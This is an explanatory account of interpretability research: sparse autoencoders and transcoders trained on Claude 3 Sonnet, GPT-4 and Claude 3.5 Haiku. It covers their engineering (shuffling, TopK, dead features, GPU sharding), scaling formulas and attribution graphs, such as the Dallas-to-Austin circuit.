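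When the team set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public try a version with the feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, this version brought up the bridge in response to almost any question. When the team turned up the code error feature on a correct program, Sonnet made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, Sonnet predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug.

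This is good evidence that the directions affect the model in ways that fit their labels. It is weaker evidence about what the features do in normal use, because the team usually had to push the features beyond any value they reached in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspected this was necessary because related features normally become active together, whereas the team changed only one at a time.

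The team also tried a way of finding directions that took much less compute. For a few concepts, they subtracted the activations on examples without the concept from those on examples with it. They could not interpret the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most, and steering with them mostly failed. But the comparison used very few examples, and the team warned against concluding that such methods do not work in general.

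### What the dictionaries missed

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred in the training text. A dictionary with N working features had an even chance of including a concept that occurred about once in N tokens. The 34M dictionary had about 12 million working features, so it had an even chance of including a concept that occurred about once in 12 million tokens. The model may still represent rarer concepts by combining features, as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

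A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of roughly a billion working features, 83 times as many as the team had. If the amount of training data has to grow at the same rate, as Templeton and colleagues suggested, training the dictionary would take 83 × 83, or almost 7,000, times as much computing. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than training Sonnet had, and that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026 the team had moved away from trying to decompose models completely.

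Some problems would remain even with more computing power. The team had no independent measure of whether it had found the right features, so it could optimise the loss precisely without knowing how much this improved its understanding of the model. Some features may also be spread over several layers, including layers after the one the team studied. The autoencoders' training data contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers, though the team thought this would be easier to fix.

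### Shuffling 100 terabytes

A sparse autoencoder learns from activations, which take up far more space than text. The storage needed for one layer is:

bytes = tokens × width × bytes per number

Activations for one billion tokens at a width of 4,096 (the number of entries in each activation), stored as 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, take up 1,000,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 8.2 terabytes. The text itself, at around four characters per token, would take up about 4 gigabytes. Even for the one-layer model, 10 billion activations of 512 numbers would have taken up about 10 terabytes at this precision.

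Anthropic described the next stage of the work in a June 2024 post, "The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability". The team had to shuffle 100 terabytes of activations, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the post by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com. If Sonnet's width were 4,096, that would be activations for about 12 billion tokens, but Anthropic has not published the actual width.

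The team shuffled the data because neighbouring activations resemble each other. Each training step adjusts the autoencoder's weights to fit one batch of activations. Bricken and colleagues used batches of 8,192, with 250 tokens from each passage. Without shuffling, a batch would have come from about 33 passages, and the autoencoder would have adjusted to the topics of those few before moving on to the next few. After shuffling, nearly every activation in a batch comes from a different passage. Bricken and colleagues also found that using too many tokens from each passage seemed to produce more dead features. Larger batches contain more passages even unshuffled, so they should depend less on shuffling.

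A program can shuffle a small dataset by loading it into memory and putting the rows in random order. This doesn't work when the dataset is larger than memory, and even a large server has only a few terabytes. Fetching the rows from disk one by one in random order would be slow, because it would take billions of tiny reads and disks are much faster at reading long stretches of data.

Anthropic's original method built the shuffled dataset in chunks and reread the entire dataset for each chunk. Suppose a machine can shuffle 1 terabyte in memory. A 100-terabyte dataset needs 100 chunks, which means reading 100 × 100, or 10,000 terabytes. If the dataset grows tenfold, the number of chunks and the amount read for each also grow tenfold, so the total grows a hundredfold. Shuffling eventually took several days.

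The team replaced this with a shuffle in several passes. With the same round numbers, two passes are enough:

1. Divide the dataset into 100 pieces of 1 terabyte. For each piece, go through the rows and put each one into one of 100 files chosen at random. Each file ends up with about 10 gigabytes.
2. Collect the first file from every piece, which comes to about 1 terabyte. Shuffle these rows in memory and write them out as the first chunk of the new dataset. Do the same with the second files, the third files and so on.

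Every row is equally likely to land anywhere in the new dataset, and the machines have read only 200 terabytes, a fiftieth of what the old method required. Many machines can work at once because no piece depends on another during a pass. For a dataset of 10,000 terabytes, an extra first pass can divide the rows at random into 100 groups of 100 terabytes, and the two passes above can then shuffle each group. Each additional pass multiplies the size the team can handle by 100 but requires reading the data only one more time.

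Shuffling the activation data is a standard data engineering problem, and solving it requires no knowledge of neural networks. Deciding when to solve it is harder. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, notes by Strad, a new graduate, on a recorded discussion among the team, reports that the researchers constantly had to choose between quick code for a single experiment and careful code that would save time later. They rebuilt the shuffle only once it was clearly slowing down their experiments.

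### Finding examples for millions of features

To label the features, Templeton and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly, along with random samples of passages that activated it more weakly. For 12 million working features, the top 20 alone come to 240 million passages.

*Enterprise AI Analysis* gives the size of the search as 100 million data points and says that Anthropic repeatedly split up the work and combined the results. Checking each of 34 million features on each data point would produce over 3 million billion values. Most of them are zero, however. If a data point is one token, with fewer than 300 active features on average, fewer than 30 billion values remain. A pipeline of this type can handle them in four steps:

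1. Divide the text among many machines. Each runs its share through the language model and the autoencoder, and records which features were active, where and how strongly.
2. Have each machine keep only its 20 strongest examples for each feature. Any example that belongs in the overall top 20 must also be in the top 20 of its own machine, so this loses nothing.
3. Regroup the records by feature, so that one machine receives everything about the first 100,000 features, another everything about the next 100,000, and so on. Each machine merges the lists it receives.
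4. Go through the activations again to sample the weaker examples. The levels are fractions of each feature's maximum, which is known only after step 3.

This gives every feature a page of examples that researchers can search and read without running the model again. Much of the interpretation in "Scaling Monosemanticity" started from these pages.

### Who did the work

Both papers list what each author contributed. For the Sonnet project, the list includes:

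| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations on a larger scale | Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly |
| Shuffling them | Jonathan Marcus, with Conerly |
| Splitting the autoencoder across processors | Templeton |
| Software to run interdependent jobs on the cluster | Marcus, after a design by Conerly, Templeton and Tom Henighan |
| Recording and changing activations inside Claude | Andy Jones |
| Example pages for millions of features | Templeton, Marcus, Conerly; Brian Chen and Adam Pearce for the interface |
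| Scaling laws | Jack Lindsey, Conerly, Henighan |
| Steering | Lindsey, who led the experiments and created the interface |
| Comparing random features and neurons | Trenton Bricken |
| Which concepts have features | Hoagy Cunningham |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists two core contributors, Templeton and Conerly, and credits them almost entirely with building infrastructure and training autoencoders. The 2023 paper, "Towards Monosemanticity", listed five, two of whom, Joshua Batson and Adam Jermyn, mainly analysed features and wrote the paper. The change in credits reflects how scaling up had made engineering central to the project.

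Some of their work was ordinary software engineering. Conerly persuaded the team to train a standard set of autoencoders regularly, so that they would notice if a code change made results worse. Templeton organised a team-wide clean-up of the code, and both took responsibility for fixing failed tests.

The division between engineers and scientists was loose, as Lindsey's work on steering shows. Strad reports that the team valued people who could do a wide range of both engineering and science. Outside research could also lead to a place on the team. Cunningham had published work on sparse autoencoders shortly before "Towards Monosemanticity" appeared, and by May 2024 he was an author at Anthropic.

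In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were only about 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. Even that team depended on others at the company, who had trained Sonnet and kept the cluster running.

### Was it only scaling?

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper responded in *EIS XIII* on the day the paper came out. He called its experiments brilliant but doubted that the team's agenda was really about practical safety. He wondered whether sophisticated "safety washing", meant to impress the media and the government, might explain it better.

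One commenter accepted that Anthropic had concentrated on one kind of robustness and left others for later, but would be more inclined to agree with Casper if the company made no significant progress on the others within a year. The commenter added that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments, but not the scaling experiment.

Templeton and colleagues said they undertook the project to find out whether sparse autoencoders would work on large models. Earlier work had left open the possibility that they would fail, either because the engineering was impractical or because large models work differently. The Sonnet result partly answered the question. The method found interpretable features at one layer of a production model, though many concepts were missing.

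Anthropic did not release Sonnet's weights, so even outsiders with the engineering skills could not repeat the experiment or run new text through the model to find out, for instance, how often the bridge feature fired on something else. They could read the example pages Anthropic published, which *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* praised for showing clearly how features split in larger dictionaries.

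## Training a 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4

In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's paper on Sonnet, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained it on residual-stream activations for 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has less about handling the data than Anthropic's paper and more about the training run. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 includes appendices on the optimiser, the processors and the failures the team had to prevent.

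### Keeping the k largest features

In a standard SAE, the penalty λ only indirectly controls how many features are active, so researchers have to try several values. Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ with four learning rates for their comparison runs on GPT-2 small, and each run made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. A similar sweep with 16 million features would take too much compute to be practical.

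The team instead used a rule called TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. The encoder scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The loss is then only the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². In the toy dictionary for "The cat sat on the", the five scores are −0.2, −0.4, 1, 1 and −1. With k = 2, the encoder keeps "a noun comes next" and "household pets". The rival description with kitchens and music needs three features, so k = 2 rules it out without a penalty. TopK also avoids shrinkage, because nothing pushes the two active features down from 1 to 0.95.

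The team tested whether the autoencoders were underestimating feature strengths by fixing which features were active and then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, these were higher on average than the strengths the encoder had produced, but in TopK autoencoders they were not. TopK also had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU for the same number of active features, and the advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

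One drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated its context. A later variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of features per token across a batch. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to a public training library, recommends it. But when no batch is available, BatchTopK needs a fixed threshold for each feature. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of BatchTopK at ByteDance on transcoders that cover all layers of a model. The unexplained variance was 27.0 per cent during training and 29.0 per cent with the fixed thresholds.

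### Reviving dead features

Gao and colleagues counted dead features the same way Anthropic did. When they trained dictionaries of 2 million features on GPT-2 small without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the features died. Only 7 per cent died in the GPT-4 dictionary, which left about 15 million working features, more than the 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million.

Dead features tend to stay dead because training adjusts a feature's weights only on tokens where the feature is active. If a feature's score is never among the k highest, its weights stop changing while the active features continue to improve. A dead feature still takes up memory, and the encoder still computes its score on every token.

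The first remedy is to start each feature's encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column. The feature then scores highest on activations that resemble what it adds to the reconstruction, so it is useful from the beginning. If the two directions were unrelated, a feature might fire on upcoming nouns but add the direction for pets. The directions can still diverge during training.

The second remedy is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead features a task of their own. If e = x − x̂ is what the live features failed to rebuild, the program takes the highest-scoring dead features, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate ê of e. The full loss is:

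L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

The team usually set α to 1/32. If the toy dictionary had no live feature for upcoming nouns, the error on the example would be (0, 0, 1), and training would turn a dead feature in that direction until its score could match those of the live features. This adds only about 10 per cent to the computation, because the encoder has already calculated the dead features' scores.

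TopK itself does not prevent dead features. The team's ReLU autoencoders also had few, thanks to other remedies such as restarting dead features during training. Researchers still use OpenAI's auxiliary loss, however. Zhuo and colleagues used it in November 2026, and 3.2 per cent of their features were dead, compared with 41.2 per cent in JumpReLU, a rival design that used a different auxiliary loss.

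### Predicting the large run from small ones

The team made as many decisions as it could by testing small autoencoders. It trained about 40 of them, with between 2,048 and 65,536 features, at different learning rates, and found that the highest rate that still worked was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of features. A dictionary 100 times larger therefore needs a learning rate ten times lower. In a forum discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of the researchers wrote that they had worked out how to scale all the relevant settings before starting the big run.

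They also fitted formulas for the reconstruction error, measured as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. For GPT-4 autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, the formula was:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

At k = 32, this simplifies to:

L = 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.20

With 131,072 features, the error is 0.42. With 16 million, it would be 0.30 if the formula holds that far beyond the sizes used to fit it. Keeping 131,072 features but raising k, the number used per token, to 128 gives an error of 0.34. That is about two-thirds of the improvement expected from having 122 times as many features, but using more features per token also makes each activation harder to interpret.

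A separate formula gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of computing. If C is that amount as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4, the error is:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084

Using ten times as much compute reduces the second term by only 18 per cent. Gao and colleagues doubted that reconstruction error was the right target, since a larger dictionary can have a lower error without having better features. An infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, without helping anyone understand the model.

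The number of tokens needed to finish training grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Ten times as many features therefore need 4.5 times as much data and about 45 times as much compute. That is less than the hundredfold increase in compute implied by Anthropic's suggestion that data and features grow at the same rate. But the team pointed out that the trend has to break eventually, because the amount of data per feature would approach zero. The 16-million-feature run did not test the trend, because the team ran out of compute before the autoencoder had finished improving.

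With k fixed, autoencoders trained on larger language models also needed more features to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error less.

The constant terms, such as the 0.20 at k = 32, surprised the team, since a large enough autoencoder should rebuild anything. They suspected that part of each activation is close to random noise. The error could also come from concepts that are curved shapes rather than straight directions. A model might store the days of the week around a circle, for instance, and an SAE would need many directions to approximate it. In experiments on 150 artificial shapes, *The Geometric Wall* (2026) found that more strongly curved shapes left a larger error even with the largest dictionaries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) showed mathematically that such shapes can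 use up so much of a dictionary that it finds far fewer concepts than it has features, but left open whether this happens in practice.

### Half a terabyte of weights

OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's residual stream. If it were 8,192, each feature would need 8,192 encoder weights and 8,192 decoder weights, and the dictionary would have:

16,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 262 billion parameters

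This is more than the 175 billion in GPT-3. Training needs several times as much memory as the weights alone, because the Adam optimiser OpenAI used keeps two running averages for every weight, and the team also kept a smoothed copy of the weights. The table assumes 32-bit numbers for the averages and the smoothed copy, and 16-bit numbers for everything else.

| Stored during training | Numbers | Memory |
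|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | 262 billion | 524 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 524 billion | 2.1 TB |
| Smoothed copy of the weights | 262 billion | 1.0 TB |
| Scores of all features for 131,072 tokens | 2.1 trillion | 4.2 TB |

A data-centre GPU of that period typically had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill almost seven GPUs. The team split the autoencoder into 512 shards. On these figures, if one group of 512 GPUs processed the whole batch at once, each GPU would hold 31,250 features and about 15 gigabytes of data.

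The usual methods for dividing up a language model were little help. Some put different layers on different GPUs, or load one layer's weights while another layer is computing. An autoencoder has only two layers, so the team divided each of them by feature. For each token, the GPUs then have to do the following:

1. Each GPU receives the activation and scores its own features.
2. The GPUs exchange their highest scores to find the k highest overall.
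3. Each GPU multiplies its winning features by their decoder columns, which gives a partial reconstruction.
4. The GPUs add up the partial reconstructions and compare the total with the original activation.
5. Each GPU updates the weights of its own features. If several groups of GPUs are working on different tokens, they first average their updates.

TopK adds the exchange in step 2. All the winners could be on one GPU, so every GPU would have to send k scores to be certain of finding them. With k = 512 and 512 GPUs, that would be 262,144 scores per token. The team instead let each GPU send only twice its average share. Here the average is one winner per GPU, so each sends two scores, or 1,024 in total. If more than two winners are on the same GPU, the autoencoder loses the extra ones.

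Large batches spread the fixed communication overhead over more tokens. Earlier projects typically used a few thousand tokens per batch, whereas OpenAI mostly used 131,072. The team confirmed on GPT-2 small that different batch sizes led to the same final error when the other settings were right.

### Skipping the zeros

Most of the work in an ordinary matrix multiplication would be multiplying by zero. With 8,192 entries in each decoder column, multiplying all 16 million features by their columns takes 131 billion multiplications per token. With k = 512, only 4.2 million of those involve a nonzero feature.

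The team wrote its own kernels, small programs that run directly on a GPU, to do only the necessary computation. One multiplies an ordinary matrix by one that is mostly zeros. The other computes only selected entries of a matrix product, which is enough for training because inactive features need no update. The team also stored each feature's decoder weights together in memory so that a GPU could read them in one stretch.

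A training step has six large calculations, and the kernels greatly reduce the compute needed for five of them. The sixth, in which the encoder scores every feature, must still be done in full because the highest scores can't be found without computing them all. In theory, the kernels can therefore make training at most six times faster. Together with the other improvements, they made the largest runs up to ten times faster than a simple implementation.

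Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance further reduced the communication between GPUs. They split the encoder by feature but the decoder by the entries of the residual stream, so that each GPU produced a finished part of the reconstruction. The GPUs exchanged only the active features and no longer had to add up partial reconstructions. On 128 GPUs, a training step took 0.36 seconds instead of 1.03.

However, current hardware still favours full matrices. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a different approach, using language models in which most weights are zero from the start. Selecting the largest values took up a significant share of training time there too, and slow kernels limited the size of the models.

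Other problems appeared only in large runs. The GPT-4 autoencoders became unstable at high learning rates until the team limited the size of each update. Very occasionally the auxiliary loss produced an invalid number, which could have ruined the run, so the program set the loss to zero when it did. Noticing these failures and tracing their causes takes experience with training large networks more than knowledge of interpretability.

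According to the paper's list of contributions, Leo Gao wrote the training code and the kernels, split the work across processors, and ran most of the experiments on TopK and scaling. Henk Tillman worked on collecting activations and explaining features, Tom Dupré la Tour on shrinkage and alternative designs, and Jeff Wu on measurements and the viewer. Gabriel Goh suggested using TopK. Gao thus did most of both the systems work and the machine-learning research, though he had OpenAI's computers and advice from colleagues such as Alec Radford.

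### A tenth of GPT-4's training compute

To find out how much the dictionary misses, the team replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. A common way to report the result is the fraction of loss recovered:

1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with activations set to zero − normal loss)

The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on a measure that compares the model's loss when it runs on the reconstructed activations with its loss when the whole residual stream is set to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. If a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 with the activations at zero, a score of 98.2 per cent means a loss of 2.18. Language models improve so slowly with more computing that a difference of this size can separate a model from one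 trained with much less.

When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute. Replacing several layers, as researchers might do to trace a circuit through them, could add further errors.

This matters for safety because the missing part may include the behaviour researchers most want to find. When the dictionary leaves out this much, researchers can't conclude that GPT-4 lacks a concept just because no feature represents it. The features can still be useful, because a feature can identify its concept reliably even if the dictionary is incomplete.

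*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) started from the 10 per cent figure and reduced such losses by making small changes to the language model so that it worked better with the SAE. The drawback is that the researchers are then explaining a slightly different model.

A good reconstruction also does not guarantee readable features. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated test gave a high score to the explanation "the word stop", which covers every case in which the feature fires but also many in which it does not. The team therefore measured both how often an explanation missed cases where a feature fired and how often it included cases where the feature did not. Larger dictionaries generally did better in the team's tests, but many of the GPT-4 features still fired on text with no clear connection to their usual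 meaning.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that fully mapping a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. At the assumed width, an autoencoder with a trillion features would have 16 quadrillion weights.

### What outsiders could repeat

OpenAI released the training code, a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a viewer with example texts for the features of both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The code's page, *Sparse autoencoders*, lists it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change and reuse it. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights or activations, or the 16-million-feature autoencoder.

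Outsiders soon built on OpenAI's work. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts a version adapted for an image model. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes a modified kernel that made training steps about 5 per cent faster. Its test dictionary had 65,536 features and needed 6.4 gigabytes of memory, which fits on an ordinary gaming GPU. Visitors to Neuronpedia can still browse OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, one of which has 131,072 features.

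A researcher with a modest budget could therefore retrain the GPT-2 dictionaries, compare TopK with ReLU, and remove the auxiliary loss to see how many features die. Checking the 10 per cent figure or the GPT-4 scaling formulas would require access to GPT-4's activations.

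## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each covered a single layer, so they could not show how the model arrived at a concept or how it used the concept afterwards. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that returned to tracing computations step by step, with dictionary features as the components of the circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

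The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already shown in 2024 how to compute such a graph with transcoders. Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia, so the central idea came largely from outside the big laboratories. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core of their calculation as essentially the same as in that earlier work. They added a transcoder that spans all layers, a way to show what the features miss, a different pruning method and a more powerful interface.

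### One transcoder for all layers

Researchers can train a separate transcoder for each MLP layer, but several layers often strengthen the same information in turn. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features.

Anthropic therefore used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a Copenhagen feature in layer 1 can replace the whole chain. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features a_ℓ at that layer and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are:

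a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W_1→ℓ holds the directions that features in layer 1 write to layer ℓ, and so on. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

L = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i)

Here y_ℓ is the real MLP output, d_i is the concatenation of feature i's decoder columns, and λ and c are hyperparameters. Tanh rises with its input at first but levels off at 1, so doubling an already strong activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. This reduces the shrinkage that affected early SAEs.

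The team trained transcoders of several sizes on Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. These are the figures for the largest ones:

| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Most of a cross-layer transcoder's parameters are in its decoders, because each feature needs a decoder column for every layer it writes to, on average about half the layers in the model. Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions. A cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for it would have about 67 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as Gemma 2 2B.

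Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training this transcoder on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Training one with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take 3,844 hours. If Haiku had the same dimensions as this larger Gemma model, training its 30-million-feature transcoder on 16 billion tokens would take 32 times as long, about 123,000 hours, or five days on 1,000 GPUs. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, so the real figure could be very different.

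Training raised the same kinds of engineering problems as the earlier dictionaries. The team had to collect activations from every layer and shuffle them token by token, and found that results were significantly worse without shuffling. Like OpenAI, the team divided the features among GPUs, but cross-layer features contribute to many layers, so the GPUs had to exchange partial reconstructions for all those layers. For the same amount of computation, this multiplied the network bandwidth each GPU needed by the number of layers in the model. The team had not yet used OpenAI's method of skipping zeros. It also suggested splitting the decoder in the way ByteDance later did to reduce communication, but did not try it.

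### From features to a graph

Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLPs gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The team had left out easy prompts, on which the original model was at least 80 per cent confident. Still, a replacement that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt:

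1. Run the original model and record every MLP output and every attention pattern, meaning how much weight each head gives to each earlier token.
2. Run the transcoder on the same activations and list the active features at each token.
3. Subtract the transcoder's predictions from the real MLP outputs and add the differences back as error nodes. These have a value but no interpretation.
4. Freeze the attention patterns, and the factors the model uses to rescale the residual stream, at their recorded values.

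The error nodes ensure that the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so this match is little evidence of the features' quality.

Freezing makes it much easier to calculate influence. A head with a fixed attention pattern only copies a fixed mixture of information from earlier tokens, and the transcoder has taken the place of the MLPs. The input to any feature t, before its threshold, is then a plain sum over the earlier nodes s:

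h_t = Σ a_s w_s→t

Here a_s is the strength of the earlier feature and w_s→t is the weight of the connection between the two. Each product a_s w_s→t is one arrow in the graph. With made-up numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 60% |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
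| Dallas | 5 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.1 | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to the feature's input of 4. The program finds each arrow's weight by comparing the directions the source writes with the direction the target reads, along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass gives the weights of all the arrows into a target, whereas patching in GPT-2 small had required new runs of the model for every connection.

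### Pruning by program, grouping by hand

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program first removes the unimportant ones. It ignores whether each contribution is positive or negative and converts it into a share of the target's total input, as in the last column of the table. If A is the table of all these shares, A² gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is:

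B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. Suppose the output "Austin" gets 50 per cent of its input from the feature in the example and 20 per cent directly from Texas. The total influence of Texas on the output is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.5.

The program keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output, then prunes the arrows between them in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the arrows. Ameisen and colleagues chose the cut-offs by hand and call them arbitrary. On a prompt about an acronym, the default cut-off left 55 nodes, while a cut-off of 95 per cent left 236.

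A researcher then has to interpret the features. The team sometimes started from labels written by a language model but found human labels more reliable. They also grouped features that played the same role on a given prompt. For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but in an acronym all that mattered was that the word starts with D. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

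Larger dictionaries can make this job harder. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and *Circuit Tracing* reports that no feature was active on all of them. One feature in the smallest transcoder, which had 300,000 features, was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. The larger transcoders captured more of the model's computation, but they also split concepts into more features that someone then had to group together.

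### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku continues with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98 per cent. It might identify the state as Texas and then find the capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

After reading the features, the team sorted them into groups. Two stood for "Dallas" and "state". The other four required more judgement:

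| Group | Features in it |
|---|---|
| Capital | Four that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", and others that respond to the idea in several languages |
| Texas | Several that respond to different subjects connected with Texas, but not to one particular city |
| Say a capital | Some that promote the names of state or national capitals, and one that often comes on just before a capital although the words it promotes most seem unrelated |
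| Say Austin | Features that promote the word "Austin", including one that responds to landmarks in central Texas |

The arrows between the groups show two parallel lines of computation. "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". Another arrow runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the graph contains the memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route.

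The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They inhibited each group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but barely affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" stopped Haiku from completing the sentence with a capital.

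A more demanding test replaced Texas with somewhere else. The team ran similar prompts about other cities, found the features for the state or country each one belongs to, and inserted them into the Dallas prompt while inhibiting "Texas". The results come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*:

| City in the other prompt | Features inserted | Strength multiplied by | Haiku's answer | Probability |
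|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas each time, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain these answers. Haiku must have a second step that takes a place and finds its capital. The experiment does not show how much of the original 98 per cent came through that step rather than the shortcut. The places outside the United States needed four times the multiplier, possibly because their features fit less naturally into a computation about states.

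Some successful interventions are weak evidence that a graph is correct. To change a feature, the team calculates the altered MLP outputs once, holds them fixed up to a chosen layer and runs the rest of the model, with attention still frozen. If the graph has an arrow from one feature to another, changing the first almost has to change the second, because both the arrow and the experiment use the same weights. Effects further along the chain are more informative, especially the effect on the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the graphs look more accurate than if they had chosen one layer in advance.

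### A few hours per prompt

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking it with interventions can take longer. In a public summary of the two papers, Anthropic estimates that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. The team had not applied the method to prompts longer than about 100 tokens.

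Most of this time goes into the same kind of experimental judgement that the work on GPT-2 small required, but about features instead of attention heads. In Haiku's circuit for adding two-digit numbers, the team at first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it was actually a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered such mistakes only because they could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 possible sums. No such complete test exists for, say, a feature connected with refusing harmful requests.

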